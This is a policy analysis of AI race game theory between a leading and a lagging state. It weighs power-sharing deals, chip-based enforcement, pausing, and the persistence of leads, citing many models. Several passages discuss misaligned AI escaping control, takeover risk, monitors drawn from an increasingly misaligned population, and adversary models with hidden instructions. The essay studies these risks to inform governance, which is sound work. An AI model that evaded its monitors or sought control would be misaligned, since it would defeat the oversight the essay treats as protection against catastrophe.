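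It is unclear whether the current American lead of several months falls in the middle range, because the model measures the gap in discoveries rather than months. The result also depends on how dangerous the accidents are and how much each ordinary discovery is worth. A frontrunner with a decisive lead would be beyond the range unless it badly wanted to prevent the laggard's accidents.

The nuclear precedent is also disputed. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, most scholars and policymakers want some system to stop nuclear weapons from spreading but disagree about whether the one built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Critics object to sharing peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. A frontrunner in AI would have more reason to worry about sharing its technology, since a hospital or a weapons laboratory can use the same chips and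 many of the same methods.

Stafford and Trager's game ends with the breakthrough. Until then, the leader keeps sharing because the laggard could resume the race, but the breakthrough removes that threat. The pact could make the contest safer and still leave the laggard at the winner's mercy, so the laggard needs some other arrangement to protect its share after the frontrunner has won.

### Bargaining before anyone knows the winner

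MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an agreement to share power has to come early, while the United States and China might each still prefer a sure 20 percent of the future to a 20 percent chance of all of it. The linkpost *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which the owner has to do before lightning strikes.

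The benefit of a deal shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict. The table assumes that both sides have moderately diminishing returns (a = 0.5 in the earlier formula) and that a contest would do no damage. Each side's minimum is the smallest guaranteed share it would accept, and the last column shows what is left to divide after both minimums are met.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Frontrunner's minimum | Laggard's minimum | Left to divide |
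|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the two sides are equally likely to win, half of everything is left over after both have received enough to satisfy them, but only a fiftieth is left if the frontrunner has a 99 percent chance of winning. If each side valued every extra bit of share as much as the last, neither would have any use for this kind of insurance at any date, and the only reason for a deal would be to avoid the damage from a contest.

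The same reasoning applies inside a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist such limits. The head of an AI lab who isn't sure of coming first may support strict rules for whoever does, but stop supporting them once the lab has pulled ahead.

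MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an early promise to share power and benefits could also help the frontrunner during the contest. If the promise were credible, laggards might let the frontrunner keep a comfortable lead, and it could then slow down during the most dangerous period without fearing that a rival would overtake it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible.

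Starting early gives both sides a reason to sign, but it gives the winner no reason to comply. Ordinary insurance works because a court can make the insurer pay. If the United States and China signed when each had an even chance of winning, and one of them then won, the winner would be like an insurer that no court could force to pay. An early agreement is therefore useful mainly because it gives the two sides time to build something that will still restrain the winner.

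Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes three possible kinds of enforcement for a deal between the United States and China: growth in repeated rounds, AI systems that help each country bind itself, and third parties that punish cheating. Repeated rounds would probably help for the same reason that small concessions do in Fearon's model. If each round changed the balance of power only slightly, neither side could gain much by cheating in any one round. Repeated rounds would help much less if a single advance gave one side a decisive lead between rounds.

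### Chips that enforce an agreement

An agreement might enforce itself through the chips that AI systems run on. The design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds a small processor to each AI chip to check what the chip is doing and, in some versions, stop it from breaking agreed rules. Rivals would worry that the maker had hidden a back door in the processor. One solution is to fit two processors, one made by each opposing bloc, and have the chip lock itself if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust the chip too, as long as it didn't think the blocs were colluding.

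Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If they examined one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip if 1,000 had been tampered with, and a 99 percent chance if 5,000 had. This would make it hard to cheat on a large training run. But smuggling a powerful model out might require tampering with only one chip, which random sampling would miss 99.9 percent of the time. Cameras in the factories and staff from each bloc would improve the odds of detection.

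These measures mostly detect cheating, and they rely on other countries being able to deter it by threatening to retaliate. A frontrunner with a decisive lead has little to fear from retaliation. Its rivals might prove that it had broken the agreement and still be unable to do anything about it.

Chips that lock themselves would be more useful, because they would penalize the frontrunner without anyone having to fight it. The protection would last only until the frontrunner could replace the chips, which might not take long if it controlled its own chip factories or had hidden a large stock of ordinary chips before the agreement began.

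The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the winner owes the laggard 0.10. A lock that would impose a loss of 0.12 on the winner is enough to make it hand that over. If the laggard could trigger the lock at will, it could threaten to do so and demand up to 0.12, only slightly more than it is owed. A lock that shut down the frontrunner's whole economy would enforce the promise no better, but it would let the laggard demand almost anything. A frontrunner might therefore accept a limited penalty that followed automatically from a clear violation, but reject a general shutdown switch that a rival controlled.

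*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could reassure its rivals, also warns that adversaries might find the country easier to coerce if it became better at making binding commitments about its use of AI. A government that cannot make binding commitments has a good excuse for refusing demands for them. The paper recommends focusing on ways to guarantee reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

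### Contracts that AI systems enforce

Forethought has suggested that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible between parties that do not trust each other. One way would be to train the AI systems that run the frontrunner's factories and armed forces to refuse any order that broke the agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

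A foreign government would need to know that the models followed the document. Current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and countries do not yet have a reliable way to prove to each other what their models will do. Even a model that behaved perfectly during an inspection would offer little protection if its owner could retrain or replace it the next day. The contract would therefore have to cover every future model, which would require control over the computers that train them.

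Mohseni describes a similar difficulty in agreements between humans and AI, where a commitment device has to bind a party that may later be smart enough to get around it. The device's terms also reflect each side's bargaining strength when they are set, so the weaker side does best to settle them while it still has leverage. In one of Mohseni's models, the systems that monitor AI come from the same population as the systems they monitor, so monitoring gets weaker as more of the population becomes misaligned. A laggard that relied on the frontrunner's AI to watch the frontrunner would have a similar problem.

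For the frontrunner, building an AI that really would disobey it is a serious step, because its government would be giving up control over part of its own army based on a document written before anyone knew what would happen. A narrow rule against invading particular countries would be easier to accept than a general instruction to treat everyone fairly.

### Who could compel the winner

If a lead is decisive in Bostrom's sense, no outside coalition could force the winner to keep its promises unless the coalition already held something the winner needed and could not take or replace.

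Control over chips is the usual proposal for enforcing such promises. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a ban on superintelligence even if some countries stayed outside it. This argument is most convincing when the frontrunner belongs to the coalition and the outsiders are weaker. If the United States broke the agreement, the coalition would lose the country with about three quarters of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan and other suppliers could still refuse to sell it new chips, but they could not switch off the ones it already had.

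Suppliers also have to act together. Mohseni points out that an AI would pay a supplier the full value of its help only if it couldn't get the same help elsewhere. If two countries can make the same part, the frontrunner can threaten each with switching to the other. A country that is the only source of something essential has much more influence, but the frontrunner then has a strong reason to build its own factory or seize the existing one.

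Spreading data centres across several democracies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, would make much difference only if the hosts had enough computing power to hurt the frontrunner by withholding it. The frontrunner would then be giving up part of its lead. In Powell's terms, it can do this safely only if the transfer lowers p, its probability of winning a contest, by less than the two sides' combined losses from one. A frontrunner that expects to win with little damage could safely disperse very little computing power. One that fears a damaging contest could disperse more, and do so gradually.

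A company can make a credible promise more easily than a superpower can, because a more powerful government can enforce it. Meng and colleagues describe how the Democratic Party ran the American South for decades by suppressing votes, but could not risk defying the US Supreme Court when it struck down whites-only primaries in 1944. An American laboratory that signed away a fifth of its computing power would similarly have to answer to courts backed by the government, for as long as the government remained stronger than the laboratory. If the frontrunner is the United States itself, a foreign laggard would have to rely on American courts and voters to enforce a promise made to foreigners.

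## Sharing power as insurance against misaligned AI

A frontrunner that beats every rival can still lose everything if its own AI escapes its control. Developers train modern AI systems instead of programming their goals directly, and training can produce misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. A system powerful enough to make its owner dominant might also be able to disempower or kill everyone, including the owner. If sharing power reduced this risk, the frontrunner might prefer a guaranteed share to more dangerous sole control.

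The need for insurance against misaligned AI is an objection to the fourth premise of the argument for refusal, that a bargain gives the frontrunner nothing else it needs. As the frontrunner's lead grows, fear of losing a contest gives it less reason to compromise, but the danger from its own AI may not shrink at all.

### Losing to one's own AI

Suppose a frontrunner is certain to beat its rivals and would suffer no damage. Going ahead alone carries a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and sharing power removes that risk. Going alone is worth 0.80, so the frontrunner should accept any share above 80 percent. With diminishing returns, it would accept much less. If a share s is worth s^a, as in the earlier formula, its minimum acceptable share is (1 − d)^(1/a), where d is the risk that sharing removes.

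| Risk that sharing removes | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

A frontrunner with a perfectly safe AI and a 99, 95 or 80 percent chance of winning would have the same minimums, because this simple model treats losing everything to a rival and losing everything to a misaligned AI as equally bad. If its returns diminish very steeply, even a frontrunner that is sure to beat its rivals would give up 40 percent of the total to remove a 5 percent risk of losing everything to its own AI.

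The calculation assumes that only sharing power can remove the risk. If another year of testing would also remove it, the frontrunner could test instead and keep all its power.

### How dangerous a race has to be

The earlier comparison between winning the race and joining an equal agreement came from Onni Aarne and James Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which also allows for catastrophe. The agreement avoids the main dangers of AI and is worth 1, while U(W) is the value of winning safely. P(win) is the chance of winning without the agreement, and P(doom) is the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both sides. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Joining the agreement pays when

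U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win) < 1.

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, a power should join if its chance of winning is below 74 percent. The 0.1 is a rough judgment. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher if countries did not coordinate.

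The table turns the inequality around and shows how high P(doom) must be before a favourite should join.

| Chance of winning | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 95% | 30% | 47% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

The risk of catastrophe needed to justify joining an agreement rises with the frontrunner's confidence but then levels off. Even a frontrunner that was certain to win should join if it valued winning at 1.5 times the equal agreement and thought a race more than a third likely to end in catastrophe. At a risk of 10 percent, an 80 percent favourite would narrowly refuse. Racing would be worth 1.08 times the agreement to it, so the laggard could change its mind by improving the terms by a little over 8 percent. A 95 percent favourite would want terms about 28 percent better.

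The model treats losing to a human rival as no better than an AI catastrophe, though a government would probably prefer to lose to the rival. Changing this makes little difference. If defeat by a rival were worth 0.2 instead of nothing, the risk at which an 80 percent favourite would join an agreement would rise only from 17 to 19 percent. The model's assumption that an agreement removes all danger matters more. If the agreement itself carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a 95 percent favourite would join only if a race carried a risk of about 37 percent, up from 30.

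Aarne and Petrie point out the most serious problem themselves. Their inequality implies that if the risk is high enough, a country wouldn't race however likely it was to win. They call this unrealistic, because a country that was far enough ahead could give up some of its dominance to make its AI safer, until going alone looked attractive again. The inequality therefore works best for a frontrunner with a modest lead, which would risk losing it by slowing down, and worst for one with a decisive lead.

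Estimates of how much an agreement would help depend heavily on what would happen without one. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. If those were the only two options, a frontrunner sure of beating its rivals would accept as little as about 27 percent of all resources, even if it valued resources linearly. But these risk figures are one researcher's judgments, and a frontrunner that worried about misalignment would not choose the 75 percent option, so it would compare the agreement with the best it could do alone.

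### Why a large lead makes slowing down cheap

The best a frontrunner could do alone might be to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its AI is safe if it wins. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers.

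The model has four variables:

- The capability gap determines the frontrunner's base chance of winning, P, which is its chance if both states make the same choice.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how closely the result follows the gap. When σ is 0.1, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5.
- The winner's advantage, W, is what a state loses by coming second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
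- The cost of catastrophe, C, falls on both states and is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

With σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the frontrunner should pause alongside a paused rival if C is at least 5.18 × (1 − P) − 1. If the rival is racing, it should pause if C is at least 19.7 × (1 − P) − 1. Both thresholds fall as the frontrunner's lead grows, because its base chance of losing, 1 − P, shrinks.

| Frontrunner's base chance | Cost at which it pauses if the rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses if the rival races |
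|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 90% | any | 0.97 |
| 95% | any | any |

A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning could raise that to nearly 98 percent by racing while its rival pauses. But 15 percent of those wins would end in catastrophe, leaving it an 83 percent chance of a safe win. It does better to pause and keep its 90 percent chance, even if it thinks a catastrophe is no worse than coming second. If the rival races, pausing cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning from 90 to 67 percent. That is a large drop, but pausing is still the better choice if a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe win is good.

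The laggard has much less reason to be careful. With a base chance of 10 percent, both states race if C, the harm from a catastrophe, is below 0.97. Between 0.97 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. At 3.7 or above, both pause.

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a similar result. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without disaster. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

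If all teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it. A leader whose lead is at least as large as e can take every precaution and still win.

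In the older model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be many times worse, which gives even evenly matched states a possible reason to stop. In both models, a leader far enough ahead can be careful without giving up its lead.

### Slowing down is not sharing

In these models, a frontrunner that pauses doesn't give the laggard a vote, a veto or guaranteed resources. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and, when W is 1, takes everything. A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of total victory still has that chance after persuading the laggard to pause.

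The fear of misaligned AI is a strong reason for a frontrunner with a large lead to slow down, but not in itself a reason to share power. A government could accept every warning about misaligned AI, spend two years of a three-year lead on safety research, and then rule the world alone.

The risk of misalignment gives the frontrunner a reason to share power only if it needs something from others that its lead does not provide. It might need a rival to hold back, access to the rival's research, or AI systems and overseers outside its control to catch its mistakes.

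### When the frontrunner needs its rival to hold back

How much a frontrunner protects itself by slowing down unilaterally depends on whose carelessness would cause the catastrophe. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful frontrunner that still wins avoids the danger.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), makes the opposite assumption. In its model, two identical countries each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, but if either accelerates, both lose c, whoever wins. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a smaller chance, x.

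Each country does best to accelerate, whatever the other does, when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 1.6. If c is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 1.6, they face a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, in which each is careful only if it expects the other to be.

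This model has no frontrunner. If one country had a 90 percent chance of winning when both moved at the same pace, accelerating could add at most 10 points, worth no more than 0.8 with the same payoffs. It would be less tempted to accelerate than a country with an even chance. But if the laggard accelerated, the frontrunner would face the added risk anyway, so it would gain nothing by being careful and would accelerate too. On these assumptions, even a country with a huge lead cannot make itself safe on its own.

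*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* extends this reasoning. If a rival would deploy an equally unsafe system, the chance of ruin is the same whoever goes first, so it doesn't affect the decision to deploy. Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an even chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing. Each side then deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 2, whether ruin would mean a loss of 10 or 1,000. With the risk of ruin included, the expected value of deployment is positive only if the prize is worth more than 12 in the first case and 1,002 in the second.

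Sharing the prize would remove the reason to hurry. For both sides to wait as long as they should in the same model, the loser's share has to be about 45 percent if ruin counts as a loss of 10, and almost half if it counts as a loss of 1,000. But these players are evenly matched, and they hurry because each believes the other is about to act. According to the paper, a leader could ignore that pressure if reliable monitoring showed that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. Monitoring could also backfire near the end of the race, because a laggard that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

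Whether a frontrunner needs its rival's restraint therefore depends heavily on how its lead compares with the time safety work needs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the chance of a safe system is 1 − e^(−λt) after t years of research, where λ is the speed of learning. If one year of research gives an even chance of safety, a frontrunner with a six-month lead can reach only a 29 percent chance before its rival catches up. If the rival's restraint gave it five years, it could reach 97 percent. It should then be willing to accept as little as about 30 percent of the total resources in return for the extra time, even if it valued resources linearly and was sure to win otherwise. If one year of research gives a 99 percent chance of safety, the same six-month lead gives 90 percent, and the frontrunner should give up at most about a tenth of the resources for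 the extra time.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth, but the current American lead of a few months would not leave much time if the problem is hard. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* expects a leader one to twelve months ahead to have too few resources for safety to make the outcome very safe. It also assumes that such a leader would lean towards going ahead and accept a large risk of an AI takeover to improve its chance of winning.

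A leader that slows down can also lose its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the leader slows down, the follower keeps racing until it catches up.

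When the danger is moderate, whether the leader should slow down depends on what the follower does after catching up. There are two stable outcomes. In one, the follower also slows down once it draws level, and both then keep to the pace of safety research. In the other, both race throughout. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down for a while and then has to race a rival that never slows down earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. So it slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same later. When the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that kept racing.

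This describes a leader that has to hold back for years better than a one-off choice does. It also means the frontrunner might lose its dominance because of a long slowdown, even if it never agreed to share anything. A frontrunner that foresees this has a reason to bargain while it is still ahead.

### What restraint would cost

Roussel and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate what such a bargain could be worth. Suppose a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the frontrunner's base chance of winning is 90 percent. The frontrunner then pauses while the laggard races, with expected payoffs of 0.57 for the frontrunner and 0.18 for the laggard. If the laggard paused too, the frontrunner's payoff would rise to 0.90 and the laggard's would fall to 0.10. Both would therefore be better off if the frontrunner gave the laggard anything worth between 0.08 and 0.33 in return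 for a pause.

This is the clearest case in which fear of misalignment should make a frontrunner generous. But it could offer money, medicines or access to AI services instead of power, and these would work just as well if the laggard wanted them and trusted the frontrunner to keep delivering them. The laggard might insist on something harder to take back, because it would be giving up its best chance to overtake.

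The laggard may also become less reckless if it has a stake in the leader's success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If the laggard expected to do half as badly under the leader's rule (e = 0.5), the leader could maintain 0.6. With two teams whose skills vary between 0 and 1, the same change in e lowers the overall chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. But a leader more than 1 ahead would already be taking every precaution, so the laggard's goodwill would not make it any safer.

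A worldwide halt would need restraint from every country able to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a halt, mainly because of misalignment. It argues that humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, but that a system able to disempower people permanently might leave no second chance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the arrangement as a verified deal that also spreads power over the technology widely.

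The commentator Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States would sign the plan. It would attract China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. A contributor to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* notes that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader. But that depends on the terms, since a laggard gains much more from a deal that lets it catch up than from one that freezes it in second place.

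Instead of sharing power in exchange for restraint, a frontrunner with a decisive lead might try to impose restraint by destroying its rivals' data centres or cutting off their chips. This would not require anyone's agreement. But the frontrunner's dominance may depend on the AI it is worried about. If only a superintelligent system could disable every rival project, the frontrunner would have to trust that system to do so before knowing whether it was safe. A frontrunner whose lead came mainly from chips, factories and ordinary weapons would not have this problem.

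### Whether rivals' research would help

Safety research might go faster if the leading laboratories pooled their results. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it. In the example where one year of research gives a 50 percent chance of safety, a partnership that doubled the speed of learning would raise the frontrunner's chance after six months from 29 to 50 percent.

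But the frontrunner may be able to get this help without sharing power in return. A laggard would also suffer if the frontrunner's AI escaped control, so it has good reason to give away any method that would prevent this, and its researchers could simply publish it. The frontrunner would also want the laggard's systems to be safe, so it could publish its own methods too.

Free exchange would fail when a discovery makes AI more capable as well as safer. A better way to get a model to follow instructions, for example, also makes it more useful to an army. The laggard might keep such a discovery secret or ask for something valuable in return. Outside researchers might also need to study the frontrunner's most advanced models, because some failures may appear only in those. The frontrunner could let them work inside its buildings, as visiting scientists do at many secret facilities, but a rival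 government might refuse to send its best people on those terms.

The case for sharing power in exchange for research is fairly weak, unless the laggard knows something vital that it will not publish. It is even weaker if the frontrunner's AI systems do most of the research, since the laggard's scientists would then add little.

### Outside checks on the frontrunner's AI

Independent AI systems could help a frontrunner detect misalignment, because its own models might share a flaw and fail to catch it in one another. Suppose one monitoring system misses 20 percent of dangerous behaviour. If a second system also missed 20 percent, but independently of the first, the two together would miss only 4 percent. If the second system missed half of what the first one missed, they would together miss 10 percent. American and Chinese models may share many weaknesses, since Chinese developers have learned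 partly from American models and developers in both countries use similar training methods.

The frontrunner could probably run this check without giving up control. It could license a rival's model or download one with open weights and run it in its own data centres. An adversary's model might contain hidden instructions, so the frontrunner would not want to rely on it alone, but it could still be useful as an extra alarm.

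Outside overseers could do more, because they could report what they saw. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that has promised to keep pace with safety research can cheat during the delay and build a lead before its rival responds. Longer delays therefore make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. These evaluators would give rivals information but no control, so a frontrunner could let them in and still make every decision itself.

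An overseer would share power only if it could stop the frontrunner from going ahead. A frontrunner might want such an overseer if it distrusted its own future judgment. Rendall and colleagues think that officials in a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A leader who foresaw this could give a veto in advance to someone less caught up in the race.

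Giving the veto to the laggard would create a different problem, because the laggard would be too cautious. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, but the winner takes nearly all of the gains. Suppose success is worth 100 in total and ruin would cost each side 20. A frontrunner that kept 90 percent of the gains would go ahead if the system had more than about an 18 percent chance of being safe. A laggard with the other 10 percent would want at least a 67 percent chance. Someone weighing both sides' gains and losses would want about 29 percent. A laggard with no share of the gains would never approve anything, so a veto would only block progress unless it came with a share of the benefits.

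Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto over the rules for AI chips might be desirable, because AI development could then continue only with the consent of everyone it might endanger. If the veto covered only chips used for AI research, and hospitals and businesses could keep running existing systems on other chips, it would be less useful for extracting other concessions. A frontrunner would probably accept this more readily than a veto over all AI chips, since a dispute would delay its next model without shutting down its economy.

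A domestic court, a legislature or an independent safety agency could also hold a veto. The frontrunner would then share power without giving any to its foreign rival. It might well prefer this if its main worry was that it would move too fast.

### The risks that more powerful actors would add

Sharing power could make misalignment more likely if it let more groups build dangerous AI. If each of five groups independently had a 5 percent chance of losing control of a system that could destroy everyone, the total risk would be about 23 percent. Adding a second builder as a check on the first would reduce the total risk only if it prevented more danger than it caused.

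Competition increases the risk of disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with public information, maximum enmity and skills between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to make up for its lack of skill.

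Economists have recently reached a similar conclusion about companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and the risk of doom rises. In some circumstances, merging firms therefore makes people better off. In a large enough market, firms race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

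A worried frontrunner could take this as a reason to stay in sole control, especially if it thinks its rivals are careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the extra motive to get there first a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the frontrunner's own chance of building a safe system and its rival's. If the loss would be 100 and the frontrunner gives its own system a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent, the premium is 10. The premium grows as the frontrunner's fear of misalignment grows, so this fear could lead some frontrunners to race even though it might lead others to share power.

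A frontrunner may be correct in believing that it is the most careful developer, since some developers probably are more careful than others. But several competitors can believe this about themselves at once, and at most one of them can be right. Each would then rush to keep the others, which it considers less careful, from winning, and would have less time for the precautions that were supposed to make it safer.

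These results count mainly against spreading the ability to build advanced AI, and much less against giving other countries a say in a single project. If a frontrunner handed model weights and chips to a rival, it would add a competitor. If it instead brought the rival into a joint project, with seats on the board and a vote on each training run, the number of builders would fall, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend such mergers. A frontrunner worried about misalignment should therefore find joint control of one project more attractive than dividing the world's computing power equally. The laggard might prefer the division, because the frontrunner could ignore its vote more easily than a data centre it owned.

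## Doubt about whether the lead is real and will last

A frontrunner could be wrong about its lead in several ways. Its rivals may already have better systems that they have not released. Its lead in AI may not give it much power over anyone. Or its rivals may catch up before it can use its advantage.

### How doubt lowers the minimum share

Suppose the frontrunner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its lead is decisive. It would win a contest with probability 0.95 if the lead is decisive and 0.5 if it isn't, so its overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.82. If conflict would lose it 0.05 of the total at stake, the smallest share it should accept is about 0.77, compared with 0.90 if it were certain the lead was decisive.

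The drop is larger if each extra bit of share is worth less than the one before. With no conflict costs, a frontrunner with moderately diminishing returns (a = 0.5 in the earlier formula) would go from demanding 0.90 to accepting 0.66. If returns diminish very steeply (a = 0.1), it would go from 0.60 to 0.13.

A few modest doubts are enough to produce this effect. If the frontrunner is 90 percent sure that it is ahead, 90 percent sure that being ahead would let it dominate, and 90 percent sure that the advantage would last long enough to use, the chance that all three are true is only 73 percent. That gives the frontrunner about an 83 percent chance of winning.

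Doubt about whether AI brings power also affects how much damage a fight would probably do. If better AI doesn't settle the contest, factories, weapons and allies will, and the fighting could be long and destructive. Doubt about how long the advantage lasts can reduce the value of winning. If the losers had a 20 percent chance of later taking everything back, even a certain win would be worth only 0.80 of a permanent one.

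### When an early lead becomes permanent

Rivals usually copy a new technology sooner or later, which shrinks the leader's advantage. Sytsma's RAND model weighs this against forces that make a lead grow. In the simplest version, where chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly, the outcome depends on two gaps, one in the quality of AI and one in how widely each economy uses it. After the initial head start fades, they change each year as follows:

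change in quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × deployment gap

The two λ terms usually represent catching up, so they are negative. For example, a λx of −0.14 means the quality gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. When both λ terms are negative, the lead becomes permanent if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz.

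Suppose the laggard closes both gaps at 20 percent a year, so λx × λz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and even a tiny lead keeps growing. If AI speeds up AI research enough to make λx positive, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, the lead grows whatever the other values are.

A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the leader is richer and can buy more chips than its rivals. In scenarios where chips are plentiful, slow investment only delays the result.

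Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The leader's and follower's economies converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

These shares reflect the assumptions Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the simulations in which the leader became 100 times richer, 96 percent had an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks such an explosion unlikely should expect far fewer runaway leads than these shares suggest.

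The length of the head start had almost no effect on how often the economies converged, though longer head starts made the runaway cases more extreme. A frontrunner therefore cannot tell from the length of its head start alone whether its lead will last. It would need to know how strongly its use of AI improves its models and how much of its extra income goes into chips.

The frontrunner would also need to know how its rivals will respond. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower starts restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader is five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps that had arisen without an intelligence explosion, but only about 12 percent of those that had arisen with one.

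### Whether winning the race would bring dominance

Even a permanent economic lead would not automatically give a country control over others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, provide new military capabilities, escape human control, or cause political upheaval. The last two could easily leave the leader weaker. To gain power from AGI, a country would also have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS thinks this could sometimes be unworkable.

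The country with the best model may not be ahead in the ways that matter. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models, and China as betting on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems. If China's bet is right, American leaders who look mainly at model scores could think they are winning while falling behind.

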